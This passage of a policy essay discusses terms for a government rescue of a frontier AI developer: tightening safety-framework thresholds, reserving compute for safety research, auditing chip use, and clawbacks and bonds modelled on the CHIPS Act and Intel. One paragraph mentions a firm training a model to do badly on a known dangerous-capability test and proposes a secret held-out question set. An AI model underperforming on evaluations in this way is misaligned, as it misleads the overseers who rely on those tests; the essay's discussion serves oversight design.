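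It can be hard to tell which changes loosen a framework. In version 3.0 Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. This could mean that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first meaning and said that the substance hadn't significantly changed. But researchers' productivity would probably double first, because progress also depends on computing power, so the clarified threshold is likely to be harder to reach. Officials should therefore review clarifications of a threshold as well. They should also judge each provision separately, since version 3.0 weakened the pause pledge but strengthened the reporting.

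### Replacing the vague terms

Courts routinely apply the word "reasonable," usually by asking what a careful company would have done in the same position and hearing experts on the usual practice. This works less well for AI developers, whose practices are new and whose frameworks have a median score of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry while each company still looked reasonable.

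"Adequate" is harder to apply, because safeguards can only be adequate for a particular purpose, and a framework may not state that purpose. The phrases "as appropriate" and "may consider" leave the decision to the company, so an auditor can confirm only that the company made one.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay shows how much a drafter would have to change. The promise applies when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that such commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited". The table shows how the example firm's agreement could replace each term, using cyberattacks as the danger.

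| Anthropic's term | Difficulty for an auditor | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly capable" | Anthropic decides whether a model could double the pace of AI progress | A score of 60 or more on a named hacking test, which the government's testers run |
| "Strong argument" | The policy sets no standard of proof, and Anthropic is the judge | Outside experts fail in 300 attempts to get past the safeguards, and an auditor confirms SL3 security |
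| "Delay" as needed | The delay has no fixed start or end | No release or internal use, outside closed tests, until the testers confirm both results in writing |
| "Significant lead" | It depends on what Anthropic believes about rivals' secret models | None: the duty applies whether or not the firm leads |

The rewritten commitment would read: "If a model scores 60 or more on the listed hacking test, the firm shall not release it, or use it outside a closed test environment, until the government's testers confirm in writing that 300 attempts to get past its safeguards have failed and that its security meets SL3." This wording allows further training, because the firm may need it to fix the model, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay development might rule it out.

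The number 300 comes from the same kind of calculation used for the hired attacks on the firm's security. If the safeguards let through one attempt in 100, there is about a 5 percent chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail. But real attackers share methods that work, and a single new method might succeed every time, so the testers should use the best methods known at the time of the test.

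The rewrite also removes the exception for competitors. Anthropic would object that a pause by one firm achieves little if its rivals carry on. To allow for this, the agreement could let the firm ask for a waiver once two other developers had sold models with the same score for 90 days. Officials would then base their decision on products they could test rather than on the firm's beliefs about its rivals.

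Precise numbers bring back the ambiguity Anthropic complained about. If the testers can say only that a model's score lies between 57 and 63, and the threshold falls in that range, the agreement should treat the threshold as reached. Anthropic says it took the same precaution when it was unsure about its own models. The rescued firm might also train a model to do badly on the listed test, so the testers should keep a second set of questions that the firm has never seen.

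### Whether firms would promise less

If a company can be penalized for any sentence in its framework, its lawyers will want to remove sentences. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability. A developer that expected to need a rescue could also remove commitments from its framework the month before it asked for help, and the rescue agreement would then refer to the weakened version.

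There is little evidence so far that enforcement has had this effect. xAI removed its thresholds the month before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic gave other reasons for its revision. But the incentive still exists, and it would be stronger in a rescue agreement than under a law with a $1 million maximum penalty.

The government can require the firm's framework to include certain minimum content, whatever it contained before, so that the firm gains nothing by weakening it before a rescue. The EU's code of practice already asks signatories for a framework that meets specified criteria. SB 53 also sets a minimum, but only for which topics a developer must discuss, not for how strict its commitments must be.

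Officials could find most of the minimum content in existing frameworks. Google DeepMind covers all four of the usual dangers, Meta describes concrete scenarios in which a model could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic has a senior employee responsible for carrying out its policy. The example firm could hardly call any of these provisions impossible. It could fairly reply that no company has adopted all of them, and that a written promise doesn't prove that a company keeps it. No existing framework has a limit on acceptable risk that is good enough to copy, so officials would have to write that provision themselves.

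The firm should remain free to publish more ambitious goals in a separate document that isn't binding under the agreement, as Anthropic does with its safety roadmap. If those goals were binding too, the firm would have a reason to stop setting them.

The agreement could also require the firm to include the minimum content in the framework it publishes under SB 53. California's attorney general could then penalize a breach as well, even after the firm had repaid the federal loan. But SB 53 would still let the firm delete that content, so state enforcement would be useful only while the firm needed federal consent to change it.

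## Reserving compute or money for safety research

A firm can fully follow its safety framework and still do almost no research into making its next model safer. Anthropic acknowledges in its draft prospectus that such research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

A rescue agreement could require the firm to set aside safety compute, which is computing capacity reserved for research on making AI systems safe, or an equivalent sum of money. If the drafters require "20 percent for safety", they also have to specify which work counts, what the 20 percent is a share of, and how long the firm has to reach it. OpenAI once made a similar promise that left most of these terms undefined.

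### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. It also expected many other teams to contribute.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said the team never came close to receiving the promised 20 percent. They said managers routinely refused the team's requests for chips beyond its quarterly budget. OpenAI did not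 respond to Kahn's questions. In April 2026 the technology newsletter Tech Brew relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team had received around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

Even so, it would have been hard to prove a breach. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or just 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI would have been on schedule when it disbanded the team if it had provided 1 or 2 percent in the first year. OpenAI might also have argued that other teams' safety work counted toward the total.

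### What counts as safety research

Suppose the example firm has 100 units of compute and uses 20 of them on work that somebody in the company calls safety.

| Work | Units |
|---|---|
| Alignment research (getting models to behave as their developer intends) | 3 |
| Interpretability (studying how models work inside) | 2 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 4 |
| Training the product to refuse harmful requests | 5 |
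| Running filters that catch misuse | 6 |

A narrow count that includes only the first two rows gives 5 percent, while a broad count of all five gives 20 percent. If the agreement requires 20 percent "for safety", the firm can use the broad count to comply without changing anything.

Filters can use a lot of compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute use. If the same overhead applied to everything a company ran, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17 percent. Monitoring may well prevent more harm this year than any research project, but if it counted toward a reserve meant for research, a company could meet the condition without funding any research.

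The narrow count suits a rescue agreement better. The firm has to train refusals and run filters anyway to keep its customers, and its framework may require both. The agreement's testing condition already covers testing for dangerous abilities, so counting those hours toward the research quota would let the firm meet two duties with the same work.

### A share of what

The share of compute that goes to safety also depends on which compute is counted in the total. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July. The share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had counted as capability work anything that advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

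Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research, but not all of it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill on training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical, safety work cost about $360 million over those six months. That is 6 percent of research compute, 4 percent of all compute and 2.2 percent of revenue. (The estimate is rough, since it applies one week's share to half a year of spending, and the two sources may not define research in the same way.)

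Journalists blurred some of these distinctions within a day. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the same disclosure as 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources going to "safety monitoring", which changes both the numerator and the denominator. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing any figure, but its draft prospectus doesn't say how much it spends on safety research.

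The safest denominator is probably all the compute the firm uses, because the firm then gains nothing by relabeling research as customer service. The total has to include rented chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, distinguishes the capacity a developer uses from the capacity it owns. The total should also include contractors' work for the firm on their own machines. Otherwise the example firm could move 20 units of capability research to a contractor and raise its safety share from 5 percent (5 of 100 units) to 6.25 percent (5 of 80).

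The agreement should also weight chips by how much work they can do. If the firm has 80 new chips and 20 old ones, and gives its safety team all the old ones, the team has 20 percent of the chips. But if an old chip can do a quarter as much work as a new one, the team has 5.9 percent of the computing power.

### Why compute and money give different answers

Suppose the example firm spends $10 billion a year on compute and $2 billion on research staff. Its safety researchers use 5 percent of the compute, worth $500 million, and account for 20 percent of the staff costs, or $400 million. Safety therefore gets 5 percent of the compute but 7.5 percent of the combined budget.

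If the agreement set a minimum of 7.5 percent of spending, the firm could still comply after halving the researchers' compute and spending the $250 million saved on more salaries. The team would be larger, with fewer chips to share. A minimum share of compute prevents this but lets the firm do the opposite, giving plenty of chips to a team too small to use them. The firm also controls its internal prices. If it pays $2 an hour for a chip and charges its safety team $4, recorded spending on safety doubles while the research stays the same.

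For a frontier developer, compute is a better measure than money, since the Superalignment team lacked chips. The agreement could also require a minimum number of researchers. It should count only compute the firm actually uses, because otherwise the firm could meet the quota with reserved chips that sit idle.

### What growth does to a fixed amount

OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had "secured to date", so the amount would not have grown with the company. Suppose the example firm has 100 units of compute on signing day and promises 20 units a year to safety research. If its compute triples each year, those 20 units fall from 20 percent of the total to 6.7 percent after one year, 2.2 percent after two, and 0.25 percent after four.

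Tripling is a realistic assumption. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year and that Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At Anthropic's fourfold rate, the 20 units would be 5 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after two. A recently rescued firm might grow more slowly, but lenders would be unlikely to refinance it in month 24 if it weren't growing at all.

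Requiring a share of current compute avoids the problem but creates a smaller one, because the firm may not have enough good safety researchers to use everything it must reserve. Five percent of 900 units is 45, nine times what the firm owed at signing. The firm would then be tempted to fill the quota with any work it could plausibly call safety research. The agreement could let officials approve a smaller increase for a year if the firm spent the value of the difference on research elsewhere.

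The period over which the share is measured also matters. Anthropic measured a single week, and a company could pick a week that looked good. OpenAI's pledge covered four years, which would let a company put off nearly all of its contribution. If the example firm had to average 5 percent over its five-year agreement, it could contribute nothing before it repaid the loan in month 24 and promise to catch up later. A quarterly minimum is safer. A large training run can occupy most of a developer's chips for weeks, so the firm should be able to make up a small shortfall in the following quarter.

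There is also a case for reserving more for safety research at the start. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI developer. In the model, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained early protects against more of them. If the extra safety compute is taken from customers, it should usually start larger relative to what customers get, and then decline. In the paper's main scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic starting assumption. These figures depend on assumed risks and are not predictions. Front-loading also suits a rescue agreement because the government's influence shrinks after repayment.

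### Proposals for a minimum share

Gan notes that a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The most detailed recent proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. It would require frontier developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Its main aim is to slow AI development while letting companies earn money.

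The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their own work and most projects will involve both. It would therefore have auditors enforce publication instead. A company would have to publish everything it does with its safety compute, including the code, except for details such as a model's architecture. It could still use the compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

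A company that must publish all its safety research may keep its best model and real production code out of the experiments, and then the results may not apply to the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project is unsure of the right balance. It suggests starting the reserve at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and moving toward 25 percent once the rules work.

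Five percent also seems a reasonable opening figure for the example firm. It is slightly above Anthropic's estimated share of all compute, so the firm could not easily call it impossible. Twenty-five percent would make sense for an industry deliberately slowing down, but a single firm held to it while its rivals carried on would have a strong reason to repay early.

IFP, a think tank, proposes that the government give companies incentives to move resources from dangerous activities to other uses if the automation of AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. This would tie up less of a rescued firm's resources than a permanent share while automation stayed below the threshold, but somebody would have to measure whether it had been passed, with the same difficulties as for thresholds in safety frameworks.

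The drafters should also say where the extra compute comes from. In Gan's model, taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models. Which option harms customers less depends partly on how the developer divides its compute. When capability research uses more than about 64 percent, cutting research harms customers less, even if they could immediately use all the compute that research no longer needs once development is complete. Gan finds that, according to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Taking the safety share from capability research would also protect the revenue that the example firm needs to repay its loan.

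### Checking how the firm uses its chips

An auditor could compare four kinds of record, and each one misses something.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job labels | The purpose an engineer gave when starting a job | Careless or convenient labels |
| Logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips | Who used which chips, and for how long | The purpose of the job, and anything run outside the scheduler |
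| Cloud invoices | How much capacity the firm rented | Its own chips, and what any chip was doing |
| A sample of projects | The code, data and results behind a label | Rare cases, and later use of the results in products |

The scheduler logs and invoices mostly establish how much compute the company used in total. If the invoices list 100 million chip-hours and the logs account for 80 million, the auditor can ask about the other 20 million. How much of the total went to safety research depends on what people were trying to achieve. Earlier research, as Gan summarizes it, found that compute can be detected and measured and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

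*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a full accounting scheme based on these records. The company logs every job's owner, chip type, running time, code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. It converts usage of different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people then sort the jobs, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. With the totals, it publishes descriptions of about 30 projects that supposedly don't improve capability. It picks these at random, weighted by compute, so a project with twice the compute is twice as likely to appear. An outside auditor verifies the result.

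If a tenth of the compute labeled as safety research went to something else, a random sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabeled project 96 percent of the time. The auditor would still have to recognize it. A project called "reducing model errors" could be meant to prevent deception or to sell more software, and the firm's short description would fit either. The auditor therefore needs to read the code and ask the researchers what they did with the results.

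Some work can't be cleanly classified as either safety or capability research. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. When compute served both aims equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Dean and Larsen are stricter and count anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Their rule is harder to abuse, but under a quota it would discourage some of the most useful safety research, because the firm would get no credit for it. A rule like Anthropic's would discourage less of this research, but somebody has to judge which aim was larger.

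Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They single out two evasions that can happen without outright deception: using outside compute and misclassifying capability work. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the method could check whether a company had cut capability research from 64 percent to 20 percent, but it would be nearly useless for checking a 5 percent minimum, since the possible error is larger than the minimum itself. In their example of a company's disclosure, research that doesn't improve capability takes only 4 percent.

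If the quota is small, the firm should have to identify each safety project in advance, publish its results and open its records to the auditor. The auditor would then check a fairly short list instead of classifying everything the company runs. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its compute figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In another review, Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data on how fast its research was advancing but redacted much of the published report. One of its founders acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A rescue agreement should at least require the firm to publish the totals and the list of projects.

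### The rule for health insurers

American health insurers already must meet a quota of this kind. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires them to spend at least 80 percent of premiums from individuals and small employers, and at least 85 percent of premiums from large employers, on medical claims and activities that improve the quality of care. The calculation subtracts taxes and certain fees from premiums and uses a three-year average. An insurer that falls short must rebate the difference to its customers.

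Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion after those deductions and must spend 80 percent of it on qualifying costs, but spends only $780 million. It owes $20 million. If it can reclassify $20 million of office costs as quality improvement, it owes nothing. The rule therefore needs a detailed definition of quality improvement, just as a safety quota needs a detailed definition of safety research.

Insurers' spending is easier to check than AI developers' because most of it goes to hospitals and doctors, who keep their own records of the payments. When a developer's safety team uses the developer's own chips, nobody outside the company has a matching record. Three-year averaging makes sense for insurers because illness varies from year to year, but it would be too lenient for the example firm, which repays its loan after two years, before the first three-year average is complete.

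The rebate is worth copying because it sets the payment for a shortfall in advance, so nobody has to prove how much harm the missing spending did. If the example firm uses 3 percent of its compute for safety research instead of 5, and its compute costs $10 billion a year, it would owe $200 million for the missing two percentage points. That money could go to safety research outside the firm, since an AI company's customers are not the obvious recipients.

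### Paying for results, or paying someone else

A quota can force a firm to use chips for safety research but doesn't ensure that the research is good. A team could meet a 5 percent quota every quarter by rerunning old experiments on larger models, without learning anything. Health insurers can likewise meet their spending quota without making anyone healthier.

The agreement could reward published results instead. A panel of outside researchers might release part of the loan when the firm published a finding that others could reproduce. That would pay for something closer to what the government wants. But good research is unpredictable, so the firm would choose topics that were sure to produce a paper on time. Publication is also a poor test of whether a firm kept its promise about resources. In December 2023, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled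 a stronger one, though by most accounts the team was already short of chips.

The other option is to put the money beyond the firm's control. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet their minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. In a rescue, the government could pay 2 percent of the $30 billion loan, or $600 million, into an independent research fund on signing day. The fund could spend $120 million a year for five years. When the example firm refinanced in month 24, the fund would still have $360 million, and neither the firm nor its buyer could get it back.

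The firm would have to repay that $600 million without ever having been able to use it, so the government might need to lend more or accept a weaker recovery. Outside researchers can't study an unreleased model from a distance, so the firm would have to let them run experiments on its own servers, under the same security limits as its engineers. A separate clause would be needed to continue that access after repayment.

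A fund also doesn't change what the firm's own staff work on. The example firm's agreement could therefore combine the two, reserving 5 percent of compute for published safety research inside the firm and setting up a smaller fund outside it. The firm would pay into the fund for any shortfall in the reserved compute. The internal share is more useful while it lasts, because those researchers have access to the newest model and the people who built it. The fund becomes more useful after month 24, when the firm has less to fear from the government and may want the chips for other work.

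## Clawbacks and other financial penalties

The payment the example firm would owe for falling short on safety compute is one of several ways to make a breach expensive. The best known is the clawback, a right to recover money already paid if the firm breaks a condition. People often use the word for any financial penalty, but penalties differ in who pays and in how much leverage the government keeps once the firm has repaid its loan.

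| Penalty | Who pays | What sets the amount | After repayment in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback | The firm | The aid it received or still owes | Nothing, unless the agreement gives the government something else to recover |
| Fine | The firm | A statute | Lasts as long as the law applies |
| Agreed damages | The firm | A sum the two sides wrote into the contract | Lasts if the duty does |
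| Performance bond | A bank or insurer, which then bills the firm | The loss or debt that the bond covers, up to a limit | Lasts until the bond expires |
| Recovery of executive pay | The executives | Their pay | Lasts if their contracts allow it |

A clawback penalizes a firm most when the aid was a grant. Taking back a $5 billion grant leaves the firm $5 billion poorer. If the government instead calls in a $5 billion loan, a firm that can borrow elsewhere loses only the difference in interest. The most detailed American model, the CHIPS Act of 2022, mainly concerns grants.

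### The CHIPS Act conditions

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section requires each recipient to sign an agreement not to materially expand chip production in China or another "foreign country of concern" for ten years from the date of the award. The list of countries also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Some exceptions apply to older kinds of chip.

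During the term of the award, a recipient also may not knowingly do joint research with certain foreign entities, or license technology to them, if the Commerce Secretary has identified the technology as a national security concern. A company that breaks either condition can lose the whole award.

The final rule, NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), requires a company to notify Commerce of any planned deal that might count as an expansion, even if it believes an exception applies. Its chief executive must certify the notice. Commerce has 90 days to make an initial decision. The company then has 14 days to object, and Commerce has 60 more days to make a final decision. If Commerce still rejects the deal, the company has 45 days to certify that it has abandoned the plan. If the company goes ahead, the full award becomes a debt to the government, with interest, and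 Commerce can refer the matter to the Justice Department.

Those steps add up to 209 days, and the count pauses while Commerce waits for information or during a government shutdown. That delay may be tolerable for a factory that takes years to build, but a new AI model could be out of date by then. A rescue agreement could copy the certified notice and the chance to withdraw, but with much shorter deadlines.

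NIST had to correct the rule within months. It had defined a material expansion as an increase of more than 5 percent in the capacity of an existing factory, which suggested that a company could build a new factory in China without breaking the condition. NIST called this an "unintended effect" in the Federal Register notice that corrected the definition. NIST could fix the mistake by amending its own rule, but officials who found a similar gap in a rescue contract would normally need the firm's consent to close it.

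NIST also worried that a parent company could take the award through one subsidiary and do the forbidden research through another. The rule therefore requires Commerce to write agreements that let it recover up to the full award if any company under common control does such research. Without a similar clause, the example firm could set up a sister company to release an untested model.

Commerce has more discretion over the expansion condition than over the joint research condition. It can waive repayment for a forbidden expansion if the company signs a mitigation agreement. Companies asked for the same option for joint research, but NIST refused because the statute requires full recovery. Officials must therefore demand full repayment even for a minor breach of the research condition, which gives them a reason to overlook minor breaches.

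### Whether anyone has had to repay

Commerce does not appear to have clawed back any factory award so far. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) had identified none that Commerce had publicly rescinded or reduced as of July 2026. An undisclosed dispute is possible, since the statute keeps company records confidential, but Commerce must tell Congress within 60 days if it finds that a company broke the limit on expansion.

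Companies may have given Commerce little cause to claw back money. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that recipients other than Intel had completed 24 project milestones by April 2026, all by their contractual due dates. But Commerce had also amended its agreements with 14 companies. One got later clawback dates and now expects to finish two projects two years later than it first agreed. The company told GAO that it wanted to add another project that it could bring online sooner. The trade may be sensible, but it shows how easily the two sides can move a deadline before the company misses it.

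In August 2025, Commerce declared void its $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit it had chosen to run a national chip research center. It argued that the government had established Natcast illegally, not that Natcast had broken a condition. Commerce reclaimed most of what it had paid out, except for $64.1 million that had gone to third parties for leases and other costs. Natcast laid off all its employees and closed the next month. Officials can evidently impose a penalty that forces a recipient to close when they no longer want it to survive, but in a rescue they would want to keep the company open.

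### How Intel's conditions disappeared

Intel's case matters because the company and the government rewrote a large aid agreement less than a year after signing it, although the news site SAN points out that Intel was not a failing company being rescued. In November 2024, the Commerce Department promised Intel up to $7.865 billion for its factories, payable as it met milestones. The Trump administration then reviewed the program. According to Engadget's *Trump administration reportedly eyes renegotiating CHIPS Act awards*, which cites Reuters, the administration disliked conditions such as union labor and affordable childcare, and was unhappy that Intel and others had announced expansion in China after winning awards.

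On August 22, 2025, Intel and Commerce agreed to convert the aid into shares. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, the government would pay Intel $8.87 billion, made up of the $5.695 billion left from the factory award and $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to produce chips for national security. In return, Intel would issue 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price. The shares for Secure Enclave went into escrow, to be released as the government made those payments.

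The government also received warrants that let it buy another 240.5 million Intel shares, about 5 percent of the company, for $20 each. It can use them if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51 percent within five years. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to deter Intel from selling the business.

The Commerce Department must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would breach the agreement, damage Intel's relationship with the government or make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations. The government can therefore use its votes to defend the existing deal, but it can't easily use them to demand anything new.

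Five days later the two sides amended the original award. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, Intel no longer had to meet the project milestones, share with the government any cash flow above certain thresholds, or follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires. It still had to obey the limits on foreign expansion and joint research. It also could not spend the award on dividends, share buybacks or foreign facilities, or sell control of the company to certain foreign buyers. If it breaks the remaining CHIPS Act restrictions, it may have to repay some or all of the money.

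The statute still requires Commerce to set completion dates and recover money if a project misses them. But the amendment redefined a project as complete once Intel had spent its full award on eligible costs, which it had already done. GAO reports that Commerce therefore considered all six Intel projects complete and stopped asking for progress reports on the old milestones. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the administration for failing to secure the worker protections in the CHIPS Act.

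The parties who write a condition can also remove it. NIST's rule lets Commerce and a recipient amend their agreement by mutual consent as long as they stay within the statute. Intel's agreement could therefore be changed without a breach by Intel or a vote in Congress, though the limits on expansion and research survived because they are in the statute. A rescued AI developer would gladly agree to drop its testing duty, and a later administration might prefer to have shares instead. Congress could prevent that by putting the most important duties in the law that funds the rescue. It would also have to define the key terms in that law, since Intel's duty to "complete" a project meant little once the parties could decide what counted as completion.

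The Commerce Department may amend its August 22 agreement with Intel to comply with future changes in federal law, without Intel's consent. A similar clause in a rescue agreement could let the government make the terms stricter if Congress later passed an AI law.

### When a breach pays

A firm that cares only about money will break a condition when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the example firm can gain $2 billion, or about five weeks' revenue, by releasing an untested model before a rival's launch. If the government has a 50% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter the release.

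| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost to the firm | Does the $2 billion breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback of the unpaid loan, month 12 | $30 billion | $15 billion | No |
| Clawback of the unpaid loan, month 25 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Bond that outlasts the loan, month 25 | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | No |

At the same chance of detection, T-Mobile's $60 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than $30 million.

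The bond only narrowly deters the breach. If the chance of detection falls below 40 percent, the breach becomes profitable again. Delay can also make it profitable. If the firm pays three years after the breach, as T-Mobile did, managers who discount future costs by 10 percent a year will value the $5 billion penalty at about $3.8 billion. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is then $1.9 billion, slightly less than the gain. Better detection may be the cheaper remedy, since raising the chance from 50 to 80 percent deters as much as raising the bond from $5 billion to $8 billion.

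The $15 billion in the first row is also too high for a firm that can borrow elsewhere. Losing the interest saving of $900 million a year in month 12 would cost such a firm $3.6 billion over the remaining 48 months. Half of that is $1.8 billion, so the breach might be profitable even while the firm owes the full $30 billion.

The government can still recover money after the firm repays its loan. In the first 24 months, the example firm saves $1.8 billion in interest compared with private borrowing. The agreement could let the government reclaim that saving until the end of year five if the firm breaks a safety condition. The firm's expected cost would be only $900 million, which is too little to deter the breach in this example but enough to deter many smaller ones.

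A company on the edge of default probably couldn't buy a $5 billion bond, because the bank or insurer would want collateral. The agreement could instead require the bond when the firm repays early. By month 24 private lenders are willing to lend the firm $30 billion, so a bank or insurer should be willing to guarantee another $5 billion. At an assumed fee of 1.5 percent a year, the bond would cost $225 million for the remaining 36 months. The firm should also have to replace any part of the bond that the government collects. Otherwise, it would have little left to lose after one serious breach.

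### Penalties that officials would not impose

The calculation so far assumes that the government always imposes the penalty when it detects a breach. Suppose that calling in the $30 billion loan in month 6 would bankrupt the firm, and its managers think there is only a 10 percent chance that officials would do it. The expected cost of the breach falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × $30 billion, or $1.5 billion, and the breach becomes profitable. A $5 billion penalty that officials were 90 percent likely to impose would deter more, because its expected cost would be $2.25 billion.

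A bond makes the decision easier because the government collects from a solvent bank. But the bank will then pursue the firm for the same $5 billion, a quarter of its yearly revenue, so officials may still hesitate.

Officials may hesitate more to impose penalties if the government owns shares. American Action Forum's *AI*, from a think tank that opposes government stakes in AI companies, argues that a government shareholder has an incentive to help those companies earn higher returns. *Wind of change*, in the newsletter betterthanrandom, put Intel's share price at about $120 in June 2026. At that price, the government's full holding would be worth $52 billion. An official considering a penalty would know that a 5 percent fall in the shares after a scandal would cost the government $2.6 billion on paper.

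The example firm could issue warrants like Intel's that the government could use only after a serious safety breach. This penalty would use none of the firm's cash, because its other shareholders would bear the cost. At $120 a share, Intel's warrants, which give the right to buy 240.5 million shares for $20 each, would be worth about $24 billion, before allowing for the new shares' effect on the price. The example firm's warrants would gain value as the firm recovered, whereas a clawback shrinks as the firm repays. However, they might be worthless if the firm did badly, and they would give the government an interest in a high share price.

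### Penalties that courts would not enforce

American courts generally enforce agreed damages if the sum was a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, but they may refuse if it looks like a punishment. A sum set to deter breaches may therefore be unenforceable, because it is based on the firm's gain and the chance of catching the firm, without regard to harm.

Suppose an untested release adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs $100 billion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the firm would gain $2 billion from the release and has a 50 percent chance of being penalized, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion to deter the breach. A court might well treat the $3 billion above the expected harm as punishment, especially if the firm's lawyers found a government memo that based the penalty on the firm's gain and its chance of being penalized.

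A bond does not avoid the problem, because performance bonds usually cover a proven loss or a valid debt up to a limit. A $5 billion bond might therefore pay only $1 billion. Congress could solve this by setting the penalty in the law that funds the rescue, since courts object to penalties that private parties set in contracts with each other. A statutory penalty would still be subject to the constitutional limit on excessive fines.

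Without such a law, officials could combine sums that are easier to defend. The firm could repay the $1.8 billion it saved in interest, which only returns a benefit it received, and pay $1 billion in agreed damages, for a total of $2.8 billion. That deters the $2 billion breach if the chance of detection is at least 72 percent, so a government that can't get a larger penalty needs inspectors good enough to reach that rate.

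### Staged penalties and executives' pay

Smaller penalties that grow with the breach would be easier to impose and to defend in court. The CHIPS Act already has a version of this for late projects, requiring Commerce to recover the award "progressively". GAO reports that under the award agreements, a company that misses the anticipated date for a milestone loses nothing, one that misses the due date loses the payment for that milestone, and one that misses the clawback date for the whole project may have to return earlier payments.

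Suppose the example firm earns its $2 billion gain at $100 million a week for 20 weeks. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, a penalty of more than $200 million a week makes every week of the breach unprofitable. The first payment would be about 1 percent of yearly revenue, which officials could demand without endangering the company. The AI Incident Reporting Act's maximum of $2 million a day is only $14 million a week. The penalty has to run from the start of the breach, because if it ran from the day of discovery, the firm would keep everything it had earned until then.

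The agreement should let the government demand the full sum immediately, rather than in stages, when a breach does all its damage at once. For example, if the firm sells copies of a dangerous model to customers in a single afternoon, a weekly penalty comes too late.

All these penalties fall on the company and its shareholders, although executives make the decisions that trigger them. An executive who approves an untested release in month 30 may have sold their shares and left before the government finds out. Recovering part of their pay would penalize them without endangering the firm.

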